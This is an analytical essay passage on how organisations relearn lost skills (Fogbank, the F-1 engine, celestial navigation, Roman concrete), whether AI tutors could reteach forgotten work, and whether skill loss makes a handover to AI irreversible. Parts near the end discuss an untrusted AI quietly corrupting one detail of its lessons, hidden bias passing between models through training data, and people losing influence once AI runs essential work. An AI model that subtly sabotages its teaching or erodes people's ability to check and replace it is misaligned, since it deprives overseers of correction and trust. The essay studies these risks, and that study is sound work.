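In the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, Philip Coyle, a former assistant secretary of defence, says that "we forgot how to make fogbank". NNSA denied losing the recipe in a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency says that anyone starting to make a complex material in a new plant should expect difficulties, and that retirements merely added to these. It calls the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original product". Outsiders can't check this because the material is classified, but NNSA did finish refurbishing the W76 warheads in 2018.

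Some arms-control groups blamed the managers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) argues that GAO had found a badly run programme, not a shortage of expertise. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, the recovery showed that NNSA had only needed to give the work some priority. Each side had a stake in the answer, because people who wanted to design new warheads had cited the trouble with Fogbank to support their case, while many arms-control advocates feared that talk of lost skills would lead to a return to nuclear testing.

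GAO's findings partly support the critics. The factory opened a year late and the warhead was a year late, so with competent management the staff might have solved the problem in time. Good management would have given them longer, but they would still have had to discover the impurity. NNSA's denial is also easier to reconcile with Coyle's remark than it looks, because the agency did have a recipe, but staff who followed it in a modern plant got the wrong material.

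NNSA got around a similar problem on another weapon, the B61 bomb, without relearning anything. It had planned to reuse an old material, found that it could not, and then failed to produce a substitute. It finally relaxed some of its objectives, which let it use the original material, and took what it needed from other bombs being scrapped. Such salvage works only while old stock lasts, and NNSA had enough partly because the government had cut the number of bombs to be refurbished.

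### Taking a Moon rocket engine apart

NASA had much more to work with when it returned to the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. *Blast from the Past* (2013) reports that 65 of these engines flew between 1967 and 1973. Dozens of others survive in museums and storage. NASA also still has the design documents, despite a popular story that it lost the blueprints.

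In 2012 engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama were considering large kerosene engines for a new rocket, but none had real experience with an engine of that size. Two young engineers, Nick Case and Erin Betts, got permission to take apart an F-1 engine that workers had assembled in December 1968 for a Moon mission that never flew.

The drawings did not fully describe this particular engine. Its designers had worked in a hurry, building, testing and changing each part until it was good enough. Workers had then made every engine by hand, leaving small differences that nobody wrote down. NASA had been prepared to fly this one even though someone had started drilling a hole in the wrong place on the metal plate that sprayed propellant into the engine, then stopped and moved the drill to the right place.

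Accounts differ on how complete the drawings are. 3D Systems' *Reigniting the F-1 Apollo Engine with Geomagic 3D Scanning Solutions* describes them as incomplete, but the company was advertising a product to fill such gaps. Even a perfect set would have shown the engine as designed, without the misplaced hole.

To record the real engine, a contractor covered it in small stickers, projected striped light onto it and photographed the stripes. The engineers then took the engine apart, and the contractor scanned the pieces. Software used the stickers to work out how the pieces fitted together, giving the team a digital model accurate down to the bolts. Some of the tools for taking the engine apart no longer existed, so for one awkward bolt the team scanned it and printed a matching metal tool in less than half a day.

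A scan records the shape of a part but not how to make it. The F-1 has thousands of welds, some of which would take a day each, yet the old factory finished an engine every two months. Case and Betts admired the welding but had little reason to revive it, because a modern factory would cast many of the parts instead. They were more interested in which imperfections an engine could tolerate. The stray drill mark was evidently harmless, whereas Fogbank had failed without its impurity, and people working from a drawing alone could easily have guessed wrong about both.

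The team next took the gas generator, a small rocket that drives the engine's fuel pumps, from another F-1, which had been on display at a Smithsonian museum. Its seals had hardened or rotted, so the team had to make new ones from different plastics than those used in the 1960s. They fired it in January 2013, and KSL reports that they completed 11 firings. According to NASA, modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s, so in one respect the team knew more about the engine than its designers had.

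The team revived only the F-1's gas generator, which produces about 2 per cent as much thrust as the whole engine, and never fired a complete F-1. They had advice from some of the people who had designed and tested the original. NASA later tested a 3D-printed gas generator, which engineers could compare with the old one, according to Airport Technology. Two companies proposed an updated F-1 for the new rocket, but NASA stayed with solid-fuel boosters, so nobody knows how long it would take to build a complete engine again.

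### Learning to use a sextant again

The US Navy had living teachers when it brought back celestial navigation, in which a sailor uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun, moon or a star, then calculates the ship's position. GPS made the skill seem unnecessary, and the Navy dropped it in stages. *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that the Naval Academy, which trains officers, cut its full course in 1998 and that the Navy ended training in the fleet in 2006. But Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, an official Navy account, says the Academy removed the subject in 2006. Both may be right, if the Academy kept teaching shorter lessons after it cut the full course.

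The Navy began teaching celestial navigation to ships' navigators again in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed lessons in 2015, because the Navy worried that cyberattacks or a technical failure could leave ships without GPS. By then many of the old experts had died. Terry Carraway, a retired captain, had founded a society in the early 1980s to keep the skill alive. It once had more than 500 navigators, but it disbanded in 2002 because too few were left.

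The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for merchant ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors, Timothy Tisch, shared his materials with the Naval Academy. The Naval Academy had also kept its sextants, despite requests in 1998 from people who wanted them for museums and yachts. In October 2015 the Navy expected to need about another year to prepare a course for enlisted sailors.

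The revival of celestial navigation training has been limited in places. Students at Annapolis got three hours of it, and Ocean Navigator reports that they learned the theory, but only those who sailed on the training yacht learned to use a sextant. Officers at the Navy's school in Rhode Island got 26 hours, including practice with the instrument. The Coast Guard Academy had dropped the subject between 2005 and 2008. It has also brought it back, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, but within a course that covers other kinds of navigation too.

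The assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to the San Diego area without GPS on its way home from a deployment in 2021 and 2022, according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*. A supervisor from the Navy's navigation course was on board. Before the deployment, one of the ship's officers had taught junior officers and quartermasters the theory of celestial navigation and then had them practise with a sextant. GeoGarage's *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025) recommends this as a model for other ships, because people can master the skill only by practising at sea. In June 2026, sailors on the main course for ships' navigators were still learning celestial navigation, partly in a planetarium, according to the U.S. Department of War.

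The Navy also chose a good time to relearn the skill, because GPS still worked and trainees could immediately check how far off their calculated positions were. Even a skilled navigator may be wrong by a mile and a half. If the Navy had waited until GPS failed, beginners would have had much more trouble finding their mistakes.

### Roman concrete

Researchers studying experts who died centuries ago have only what those experts built and wrote. Roman builders made concrete from lime, volcanic ash and lumps of rock, and some of their harbours and domes have lasted for about 2,000 years. Builders largely stopped using it on that scale as the western empire declined. The knowledge never disappeared completely. Later Italian builders went on using volcanic ash, and copies survived of a book from the first century BC in which the architect Vitruvius described the ingredients. But Vitruvius left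 out much of what a Roman builder would have learned on site.

In 2023 Admir Masic of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues published a study of concrete from a Roman city wall at Privernum, south-east of Rome. The concrete contained small white lumps of lime, which earlier researchers had often blamed on careless mixing. Masic's team concluded that the builders had used quicklime, which becomes very hot when it meets water, and that the lumps later helped the concrete to repair itself. Water that seeps into a crack dissolves some of the lime, which hardens again and fills the gap. The team made new concrete with and without quicklime, cracked it and ran water through the cracks. The cracks in the quicklime concrete sealed within two weeks, but the other concrete kept leaking.

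The idea that Roman builders made concrete with quicklime conflicted with Vitruvius, who wrote about lime that had already been mixed with water. In December 2025, Masic's team reported support for the idea from Pompeii, where the eruption of AD 79 had buried a half-finished building site. Builders there had left piles of quicklime and volcanic ash mixed together dry. The unfinished site preserved a step that nobody can see in a finished wall.

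Researchers now have a plausible account of how the Romans made some of their concrete, and they can make something similar. They haven't recovered the builders' judgement, such as how to tell good ash from bad or when a mixture was ready, and they can't be sure that their own blocks will last for 2,000 years. The surviving buildings probably make Roman concrete look better than it generally was, since much of the worst must have fallen down long ago. Modern builders didn't have to wait for this research, because engineers had developed modern cement through their own experiments by the nineteenth century, long before anyone could explain the white lumps in Roman concrete.

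### Comparing the recoveries

| Capability | Years out of use | What survived | Time to recover | Known cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 15 | Few records, a pilot line, hardly any experienced staff | About 8 years | 69 million dollars over budget | Production resumed in 2008 |
| F-1 gas generator | About 40 | Drawings, dozens of engines, some of the original engineers | Months | Unknown | One component fired, but no new engine |
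| Celestial navigation in the US Navy | 5 for ships' navigators, about 10 for enlisted sailors | Books, sextants, teachers at another academy | About a year to prepare the enlisted course | Unknown | A voyage of 1,800 nautical miles, but little practice for most students |
| Roman concrete | More than 1,000 | Buildings, one book, a half-finished site | Decades of research | Unknown | A likely method, with its long-term durability untested |

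The number of years a capability has been out of use is a poor guide to how hard it will be to recover. NASA took less time to fire a component after a 40-year gap than NNSA took to make Fogbank after a gap of about 15 years, because NASA had the original part and only needed to make it work, while NNSA had to manufacture something new. The Navy's sailors had an easier task than either, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to their teachers, because celestial navigation is also simpler than making Fogbank and textbooks described it thoroughly.

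In all four cases, somebody thought the capability worth recovering and found the money to do it. If a firm gives up halfway, or nobody tries, there is usually no official report, so the table probably makes recovery look easier than it is. It also leaves out what may be the most common outcome, in which people find another way to do the job and never learn whether they could have recovered the old one.

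### Recording knowledge before people leave

Some organisations now try to record what their experts know before they retire. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024) describes the laboratory's weapons library, which has tens of millions of items and where librarians, archivists and historians rescue old film and digitise documents. The staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the collection by hand, so the laboratory uses AI to read the documents, summarise them and pick out keywords. Researchers can put questions to a chatbot called Terrier, which searches more than two million documents and shows the relevant results.

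Detailed records can still be useful decades later. Workers at the now-closed Rocky Flats plant documented how they made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads, and Los Alamos draws on those documents to make its own cores. The engineers designing a new warhead, the W93, write down their decisions and the reasons for them as they go, which should be more reliable than asking them thirty years later.

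Another team at Los Alamos films experts, many of them close to retirement, as they explain how they worked and why they made particular decisions. In eight years it has made more than 100 recordings, at a laboratory with about 3,000 technical staff. The team started too late for some subjects. Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who directed nuclear tests, says that people in his day passed on what they knew from person to person, and "now a lot of it is gone". More than half of the current staff have worked there for less than five years.

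Films and documents will still have gaps where experts, like the laser builders, didn't realise something needed explaining. An organisation could find these gaps by asking newcomers to do the job from the records alone while an expert is still around to see what goes wrong. NNSA could have tried this with Fogbank, because the pilot line survived when the main plant closed. If new staff had used the line to make a small batch every few years, they might have discovered that the records were inadequate before almost everyone who could help had left.

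## Could AI teach people what they have forgotten?

When NNSA tried to make Fogbank again, it had hardly anyone left to ask. People who took work back from AI might have an easier time, because the AI would still be doing the job. It would not retire or get out of practice, and copies of it could coach every trainee in a country at once. In the most hopeful case, people could relearn a profession that had lapsed for thirty years in little more time than it once took to train a beginner.

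To teach people a skill they have forgotten, an AI would need to have the unwritten parts of the skill as well as the written ones, and be able to pass them on to people who work with their hands. People would also need an AI they could still run and trust.

### How much unwritten knowledge does AI have?

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models lack much of what laboratory scientists know because the models learn from published text. Papers rarely mention that a chemical varies between suppliers, or that a method works only with a particular adjustment. Journals also publish few failures. Several groups might test a promising battery material and give up on it without publishing their results, and a model that had read every paper on the subject would still recommend it. Training the model on more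 papers or letting it search them would not help, because the papers don't contain this information.

This is a good argument about models that learn from papers, but one of Bisht and colleagues' own examples suggests that the gap can be filled. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on failed experiments that chemists had never published. The model then outperformed experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new compounds. Collins would call the missing knowledge relational, because the chemists could have shared it but hadn't.

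Researchers are now trying to give AI more of this material. *Notes2Skills* (2026) describes a way to turn laboratory notebooks into instructions for AI while recording how sure the scientist was of each point. In tests based on three laboratory sessions, it was the only method that neither acted on the scientist's guesses nor ignored firm instructions. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, describes recordings of skilled work from the worker's viewpoint, some of which also track where the worker looks. But it warns that having many recordings does not show that anyone learns better from them.

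Many of the scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) doubted that AI could match their practical knowledge. One had worked in a laboratory that considered using AI to place fragile organoids (miniature organs grown from cells) under a microscope, but decided that a person would be more reliable. Another said that planning a whole experiment depends on knowing the layout of one's own laboratory. These doubts are reasonable for an AI that has never worked in the laboratory, but one that had run it for thirty years would presumably know the layout.

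By then the AI would also have learned from its own mistakes. Bisht and colleagues accept that AI can do this in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds. They expect much slower progress with new materials, because a single attempt can take months and somebody still has to interpret the result. An AI that ran a chemical plant would be somewhere in between, since it would soon be clear whether most adjustments had worked. It might eventually learn things about the plant that no human operator knew.

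### Skill that AI cannot explain

That knowledge might be hard to pass on. A neural network's skill lies in billions of numbers that change during training, and people can't learn the skill simply by reading those numbers. If an operator asks the AI why it closed a valve, the reason it gives may not be the real one. The AI might also preserve some accidental feature of the process without identifying it as important, as the makers of Fogbank did with their impurity.

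Even if an AI correctly explained how it does a job, people might not be able to use the explanation. If the AI detects faults by comparing two thousand sensor readings every second, no operator could copy its method. Operators would need a method that people can carry out, such as listening for a change in the sound of a pump. Their predecessors may have known one, but the AI would not have needed to learn it.

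AI can still help someone learn a skill it can't explain, provided it can recognise good work. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores trainees on a surgical simulator every fifth of a second, from −1 for a novice to 1 for an expert. A trainee given such a score could try different movements and keep those that raised it, much as Nyíri learned to cycle by falling off. But she would learn whatever raised the score, so someone would have to make sure the score measured good surgery.

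### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a real biology laboratory. The researchers worried that AI might help untrained people do dangerous work, but their result also matters to anyone who hopes to relearn a craft from AI. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, and taught them no laboratory technique beyond safety. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

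The main measure was whether people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through each task's steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular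 biology?* that it deliberately made the conditions very challenging.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some techniques better from a demonstration than from text. Many participants also made limited use of the models' abilities, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed them a picture. But people who used AI more did no better. Beginners may not have known what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and on one task the models often gave wrong details. People relearning a skill after the last experts had gone would have the same difficulty.

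The trial's researchers had expected one of the tasks to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the people with only the internet managed it, as did 69 per cent of those with AI. Evidently people can learn some tacit laboratory skills from videos and repeated attempts.

AI was already much more helpful with biology that people can do at a desk than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on desk-based problems than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. An AI's ability to answer such questions was evidently not enough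 to get beginners through the practical work.

The trial no longer shows what the best AI can do, because companies have since released several generations of stronger models. Even in 2025, some findings were more optimistic. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI in internal studies by the UK's AI Security Institute. Measuring how much newer models help would take another large trial. They might help most if they could watch the learner's hands, which a typed conversation doesn't allow.

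### Coaching people while they work

Some newer systems track the learner's movements. *WeldAR* (Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2026) built a headset into a welding helmet and attached a motion sensor to the torch. Learners saw a warning whenever their speed, torch angle or distance from the metal was wrong. Noise and glare make it hard for an instructor to give such advice during a weld.

The researchers taught 24 beginners with both the headset and instructional videos. Half started with the headset, and in their first test without help, they controlled the torch better than those who had started with videos. The test came straight after the training and measured how the torch moved, not how strong the weld was. The headset compared each movement with standard ranges that people had already worked out, so it didn't have to determine what good welding was.

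*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) reports a test of AI guidance on physical tasks such as applying a tourniquet. People succeeded in 70 per cent of first attempts with AI, 29 per cent with paper instructions and 20 per cent with no help. Those who had used AI the first time then succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts without it. Some of the improvement over unaided first attempts probably came from having done the task once before.

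*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three randomised trials with 281 medical students who had never operated. It found no significant difference in technical skill between students coached by AI and those taught by human experts, but the results varied between trials. In one, students coached by AI averaged 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, and those taught by experts averaged −0.62. In another, the experts' students did slightly better, averaging −0.20 against −0.32. Hanna and colleagues found a small advantage for AI on a different scale, but it came mostly from one study with a high risk of bias. They concluded that the evidence does not support replacing human instructors.

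All of these surgical trials used simulators, and even the best group scored well below an expert. The trials suggest that AI can help beginners early in their training, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps during the years of supervised operations that follow.

People may also want a teacher who can touch them. *CANINE* (2026) describes an AI coach for blind and partially sighted people learning to walk with a robot guide dog. Seventy per cent of participants preferred a human expert, partly because the expert could adjust their posture by hand. Five people came back two weeks later and had kept their skills. This is encouraging, but five people are far too few to show how long such learning lasts.

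### Trials of AI tutors

The evidence that AI can teach knowledge people have already written down is much better. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people, mostly American students, on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Participants took a test, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterward they took another test with new questions and no help. The AI tutors were 13 ordinary chatbots with short instructions on how to teach.

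In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, with or without AI. Two British trials involved school pupils. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI platform with pupils' usual revision for science exams. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked every message from Google's AI tutor before a pupil saw it.

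| Trial | Learners in the results | Alternative to AI | How the AI group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 | Unrelated videos | 6.2 percentage points better |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 | Expert human tutors | 0.6 points worse, which could be chance |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Studying without AI | 7.2 points better at once, 3.9 points better a week later |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | 644 | Usual revision | 2.6 marks better (0.33 standard deviations) |
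| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 | Human tutors | At least as well |

Northcutt and colleagues could rule out an overall gap of more than about two points between AI and human tutors, although human tutors may still have been better at teaching the verbal questions. Out of 27 questions, the AI group answered between one and a half and two more correctly than people who had watched videos. The researchers did not test how much people would have gained from an hour of practice questions on their own, so practice may explain part of that lead.

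The other trials have weaknesses too. Nearly a third of the pupils in the science trial missed the final test, and more of them came from the group without AI, which could have distorted the result. In the trial of Google's tutor, the supervisors approved about three quarters of its messages with little or no change but rewrote the rest, which nobody would be able to do after a profession had died out.

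Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI, compared with about 0.29 from human tutoring programmes. Results vary widely between studies. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review of AI in mathematics teaching, includes one study of 86 pupils with an effect of −0.40 standard deviations and another of 60 pupils with an effect of 1.62. Small studies produce extreme results partly by chance, but the design of the tutor also matters. For example, the mathematics tutor that gave only hints avoided most of the harm done by the one that gave solutions.

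Researchers have rarely checked whether the learning lasts. Northcutt and colleagues tested people only on the same day they learned. Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and by then the AI group's lead had shrunk by nearly half and might have been due to chance. Skills usually fade over months, so even a week is a short test.

Former practitioners might get more from an AI teacher than beginners would. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026), in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers'. The seniors may have been better at judging what the AI wrote. Retired experts would also relearn faster than beginners could learn, but there will be fewer of them the longer AI has done the work.

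All of these tutors taught subjects that people still understood. Former exam writers set the questions for Northcutt and colleagues, so people could be confident that a higher score meant a student had learned something true. For a forgotten craft, people might have to rely on the AI to set the exam as well as teach the course.

AI's greatest advantage is that it could teach far more people than a handful of surviving experts could. The cheapest AI tutor Northcutt and colleagues tested cost about seven cents a session, compared with their estimate of 75 dollars an hour for a human tutor. Even with a cheap tutor, trainees would still need equipment, materials and real cases to practise on.

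### If the AI is gone, broken or untrusted

People may want their skills back because they have lost access to the AI or no longer trust it, and in either case they might not be able to rely on it to teach them.

People would be in the best position to relearn a skill from AI if they had chosen to stop relying on it. If voters decided that doctors should read all medical scans again, the AI would still work, and trainees could check their readings against it, as American sailors checked their positions against GPS. The change would need years of notice. If a foreign supplier cut off the service overnight, hospitals would be no better off than if the AI had broken down.

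If the AI failed, for example because of a cyberattack or a long power cut, people would need the skill immediately. Even an excellent tutor could not train a radiologist in a week. Only people who already had the skill could help at first, although an AI tutor could train others if the failure lasted for years.

An offline archive would make this possible. It could hold a working copy of an AI model on computers its users controlled, with no connection to the company that made it. The cheapest tutor in the trial by Northcutt and colleagues was Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download and that is small enough to run on one powerful computer. Its students gained about as much as students with human tutors, so an archived tutor would not have to be one of the largest models.

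But Gemma only had to teach standard mathematics and English. To teach people to run a particular chemical plant, an archive would need the AI that ran the plant, its records, and a simulator for trainees to practise on. Somebody would have to update all of these whenever the plant changed. The archive would also need electricity and spare parts, which might be scarce in the emergency that made people need it.

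AI can also fail by getting worse at the work while still doing it. Its lessons might then contain the same errors as its decisions. An older version would help if the errors were recent, and engineers could run several versions on the same cases to find when the answers changed. If the errors had been there from the start, every version would have them.

Loss of trust would be harder to deal with. People might suspect that the AI was serving its maker, an attacker or some aim of its own. If it refused to teach, they would at least know. It would be worse if it taught everything correctly except for one detail, since a single lead of the wrong length was enough to stop a TEA laser from working.

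Asking several AI systems would protect against errors less than it seems. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four companies to propose scientific hypotheses, and found that their answers tended to converge. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

An older model built before the trouble began might be safer than a newer one that had learned from the suspect AI. Bisht and colleagues describe an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2026), in which one model picked up another's bias by training only on number sequences the other had produced. No single sequence showed the bias, so inspecting the archive's training material might not reveal a problem. Older models are less likely to have inherited a recent fault, but they will also know less about how people or machines now do the work.

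Trainees could check some lessons without trusting any AI. A bad weld, for example, will break under load. It may take years to find out whether a medical scan was read correctly. And if the bakers who shared a standard for bread are gone, there is no independent test of whether the AI reproduces that standard correctly.

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes a "Sovereignty Trap", in which people depend on AI for so long that recovering their own judgement becomes too difficult. The paper offers no measurements, but this could plausibly happen to a profession. If nobody still knew the work, people would have to learn it from AI without being able to judge whether the lessons were any good. A small group who had kept practising without AI could prevent this by recognising bad lessons, even if they were too few to do all the work or teach everyone else.

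## Does the loss of human skill make a handover to AI irreversible?

The argument that a loss of skill could settle the question of AI succession by default goes like this:

1. Putting off a decision on AI succession is worth something only if people can still refuse when they come to decide.
2. To refuse, people must either do without the work that AI does or replace the AI.
3. To replace it, they need the capability to do the work themselves.
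4. That capability decays while AI does the work.
5. A long enough delay can therefore settle the matter without anyone having decided it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them needs some qualification.

### Waiting and refusing

The first premise is slightly too strong. Even people who were bound to hand over power might gain by waiting, because they could learn more about which AI systems to hand it to. An essay from Forethought, a research group, argues that we should aim for some kind of handover. Its author worries that AI might lock in the moral beliefs of people alive today, and so prefers AI systems that keep questioning those beliefs. But anyone choosing between AI systems has to be able to reject a bad one. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a forum post, proposes giving the first systems only modest aims and leaving bigger projects, including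 a long reflection, until AI understands human values better. That plan also needs people who can still step in if the first systems turn out badly.

The second premise leaves out partial refusals. *Types of handoff to AIs* distinguishes between handing over trust and handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put an AI in a position to do them serious harm if it chose to. They hand over decisions when they let the AI choose what to do, even if somebody still formally approves each choice. A country could trust AI to run its power stations while its parliament decided how much electricity to generate and who should pay for it. If parliament had handed over those decisions as well, it could take them back without anyone learning to run a power station, but the country would have to replace the AI to withdraw its trust.

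A society that has lost the skill to do the work might still replace one AI with another, which takes far less human skill than doing the work. This would help if one company's system had gone wrong, but not if people had come to distrust AI in general or had decided after long thought that they did not want to depend on it.

People might also do without the work altogether. Societies often drop skills and seldom want them back. Hardly anyone in a rich country can thresh grain by hand, for example. But when machines replaced hand threshing, other people knew how to build and mend them, so people could still turn wheat into flour. If AI did the farming and also built and repaired the machinery, no other trade would have taken over the knowledge. People are also poor at predicting which skills they will miss, as the US Navy found when it had to bring back the sextant. Still, most of the skills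 that people lose to AI probably won't matter much, and the argument concerns work that a society cannot do without.

### Giving orders without knowing the work

One objection to the third premise is that authority does not depend on being able to do the work. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing any surgery, and voters can dismiss a government that few of them could run. A commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs* similarly argues that employees could wreck most companies if they all decided to, yet shareholders spend little time watching them because employees have good reason not to do so.

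In all these cases, though, somebody else can take over the work. The patient can go to another surgeon, voters can elect the opposition, and shareholders can replace the management. All of them can give orders without knowing how to do the job because they can find someone else who does. If only AI could do the work, ordering it to stop would mean going without the work, and everyone would know it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access to a system but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

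People also need some knowledge of the work to tell whether an AI is doing it well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a future in which people can delegate a task but cannot judge the result. *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy* adds that developers use human feedback to improve AI, and that people who had lost their expertise might catch only its superficial mistakes. This is a bigger problem for work whose flaws only an expert would notice, such as a power company's neglected maintenance, than for work whose failures are obvious to anyone, such as a blackout.

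So a weaker form of the third premise holds. Someone independent of the AI must be able to do the work, but it need not be the person giving the orders.

### Does capability have to decay?

There is good reason to accept the fourth premise for a profession that stops training beginners, because its last members will retire within about forty years. The evidence for the premise is much weaker when experts keep working beside AI.

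People have often learned a skill starting from almost nothing, and some accounts overstate how hard it is to recover a lost one. NNSA had hardly any experienced staff when it set out to make Fogbank again, and it succeeded in about eight years. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that delegated a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. This is because the model assumes that the speed of learning depends on how much capability people still have, so a society with almost none hardly learns at all. The paper's other conclusion, that very reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable, is more believable, and Bainbridge made a similar point.

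It can also be hard to say whether a skill has decayed or changed. *Bun's migration from Zig to Rust as a potential case study* describes how Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, changed programming language in May 2026. An AI system, Claude Code, rewrote it almost entirely by itself in six days, and the code grew from about 600,000 lines to more than a million. The developers had once known their code line by line, and the post presents the episode as a small model of people losing control.

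Several commenters disagreed. One argued that higher-level skills were replacing the developers' coding skills, and that they could now do more with software than before. Another replied that the developers had lost the ability to keep track of how their own program was put together. A simple way to test whether they had lost it would be to have them fix a serious fault without AI.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) gives a more general reason to expect decay. He estimates that the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching to keep civilisation going. They had no alternative, because written knowledge was useless until someone learned it. Machines can now use knowledge by themselves, which removes the practical reason for passing it on. Once that reason is gone, Russell thinks, it will be "very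 hard to reverse the process". He calls this a tragedy of the commons. One person may see no point in spending years learning what a machine already knows, but if everyone thinks that way, humanity loses its independence.

The loss would be easier to repair than the figure of a trillion person-years suggests. That is about ten years for each person who has ever lived, and most of that time went on teaching the same things to one generation after another. People who wanted to restart this teaching would have to train only one generation, though that would still be hard with few or no teachers.

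Russell's point about motives is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on AI behaving badly. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) imagines well-designed machines that offer to stand back so that people have to exert themselves. He suspects that people would find this tiring and would build slightly more helpful machines. He therefore hopes for a cultural movement that would teach people to value their own abilities. He compares it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta, which suggests he thinks it would demand a lot of people.

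### Losing influence without losing skill

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the best-known case that people could lose control of their future without any AI setting out to seize it. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems have always depended on people to function.

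Companies need workers, so they pay them a large share of what the economy produces, and the workers decide how to spend it. Labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens, and those citizens have less say in government.

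If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would no longer need people in these ways, and any that insisted on human workers would fall behind. Losses in one area would also lead to losses in others, since companies that grew rich by replacing people could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, because the institutions they would normally use to correct a mistake would no longer respond to them. In the worst case, people would be unable to secure their own food or energy.

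Loss of skill plays only a small part in this argument, through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. When companies and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill, which makes them more likely to need the AI. The decline could begin years before AI is good enough to do the job. But the main argument would hold even if nobody lost any skill. A radiologist who had kept all her skills would still lose her bargaining power if AI could read scans for a hundredth of the price.

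*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives the loss of skill a much larger role. In Sahoo's account, governments facing one crisis after another come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. Officials then get less practice, until they can no longer challenge what the AI recommends. Once human capability falls below a certain level, rebuilding it would mean taking money from urgent needs and from AI systems that work well, which no sensible institution would choose to do. In Sahoo's simulations, governments reach this point after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast. The economic reasoning is plausible without them, since a government that had AI to do the work would find it hard to justify paying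 people to relearn it.

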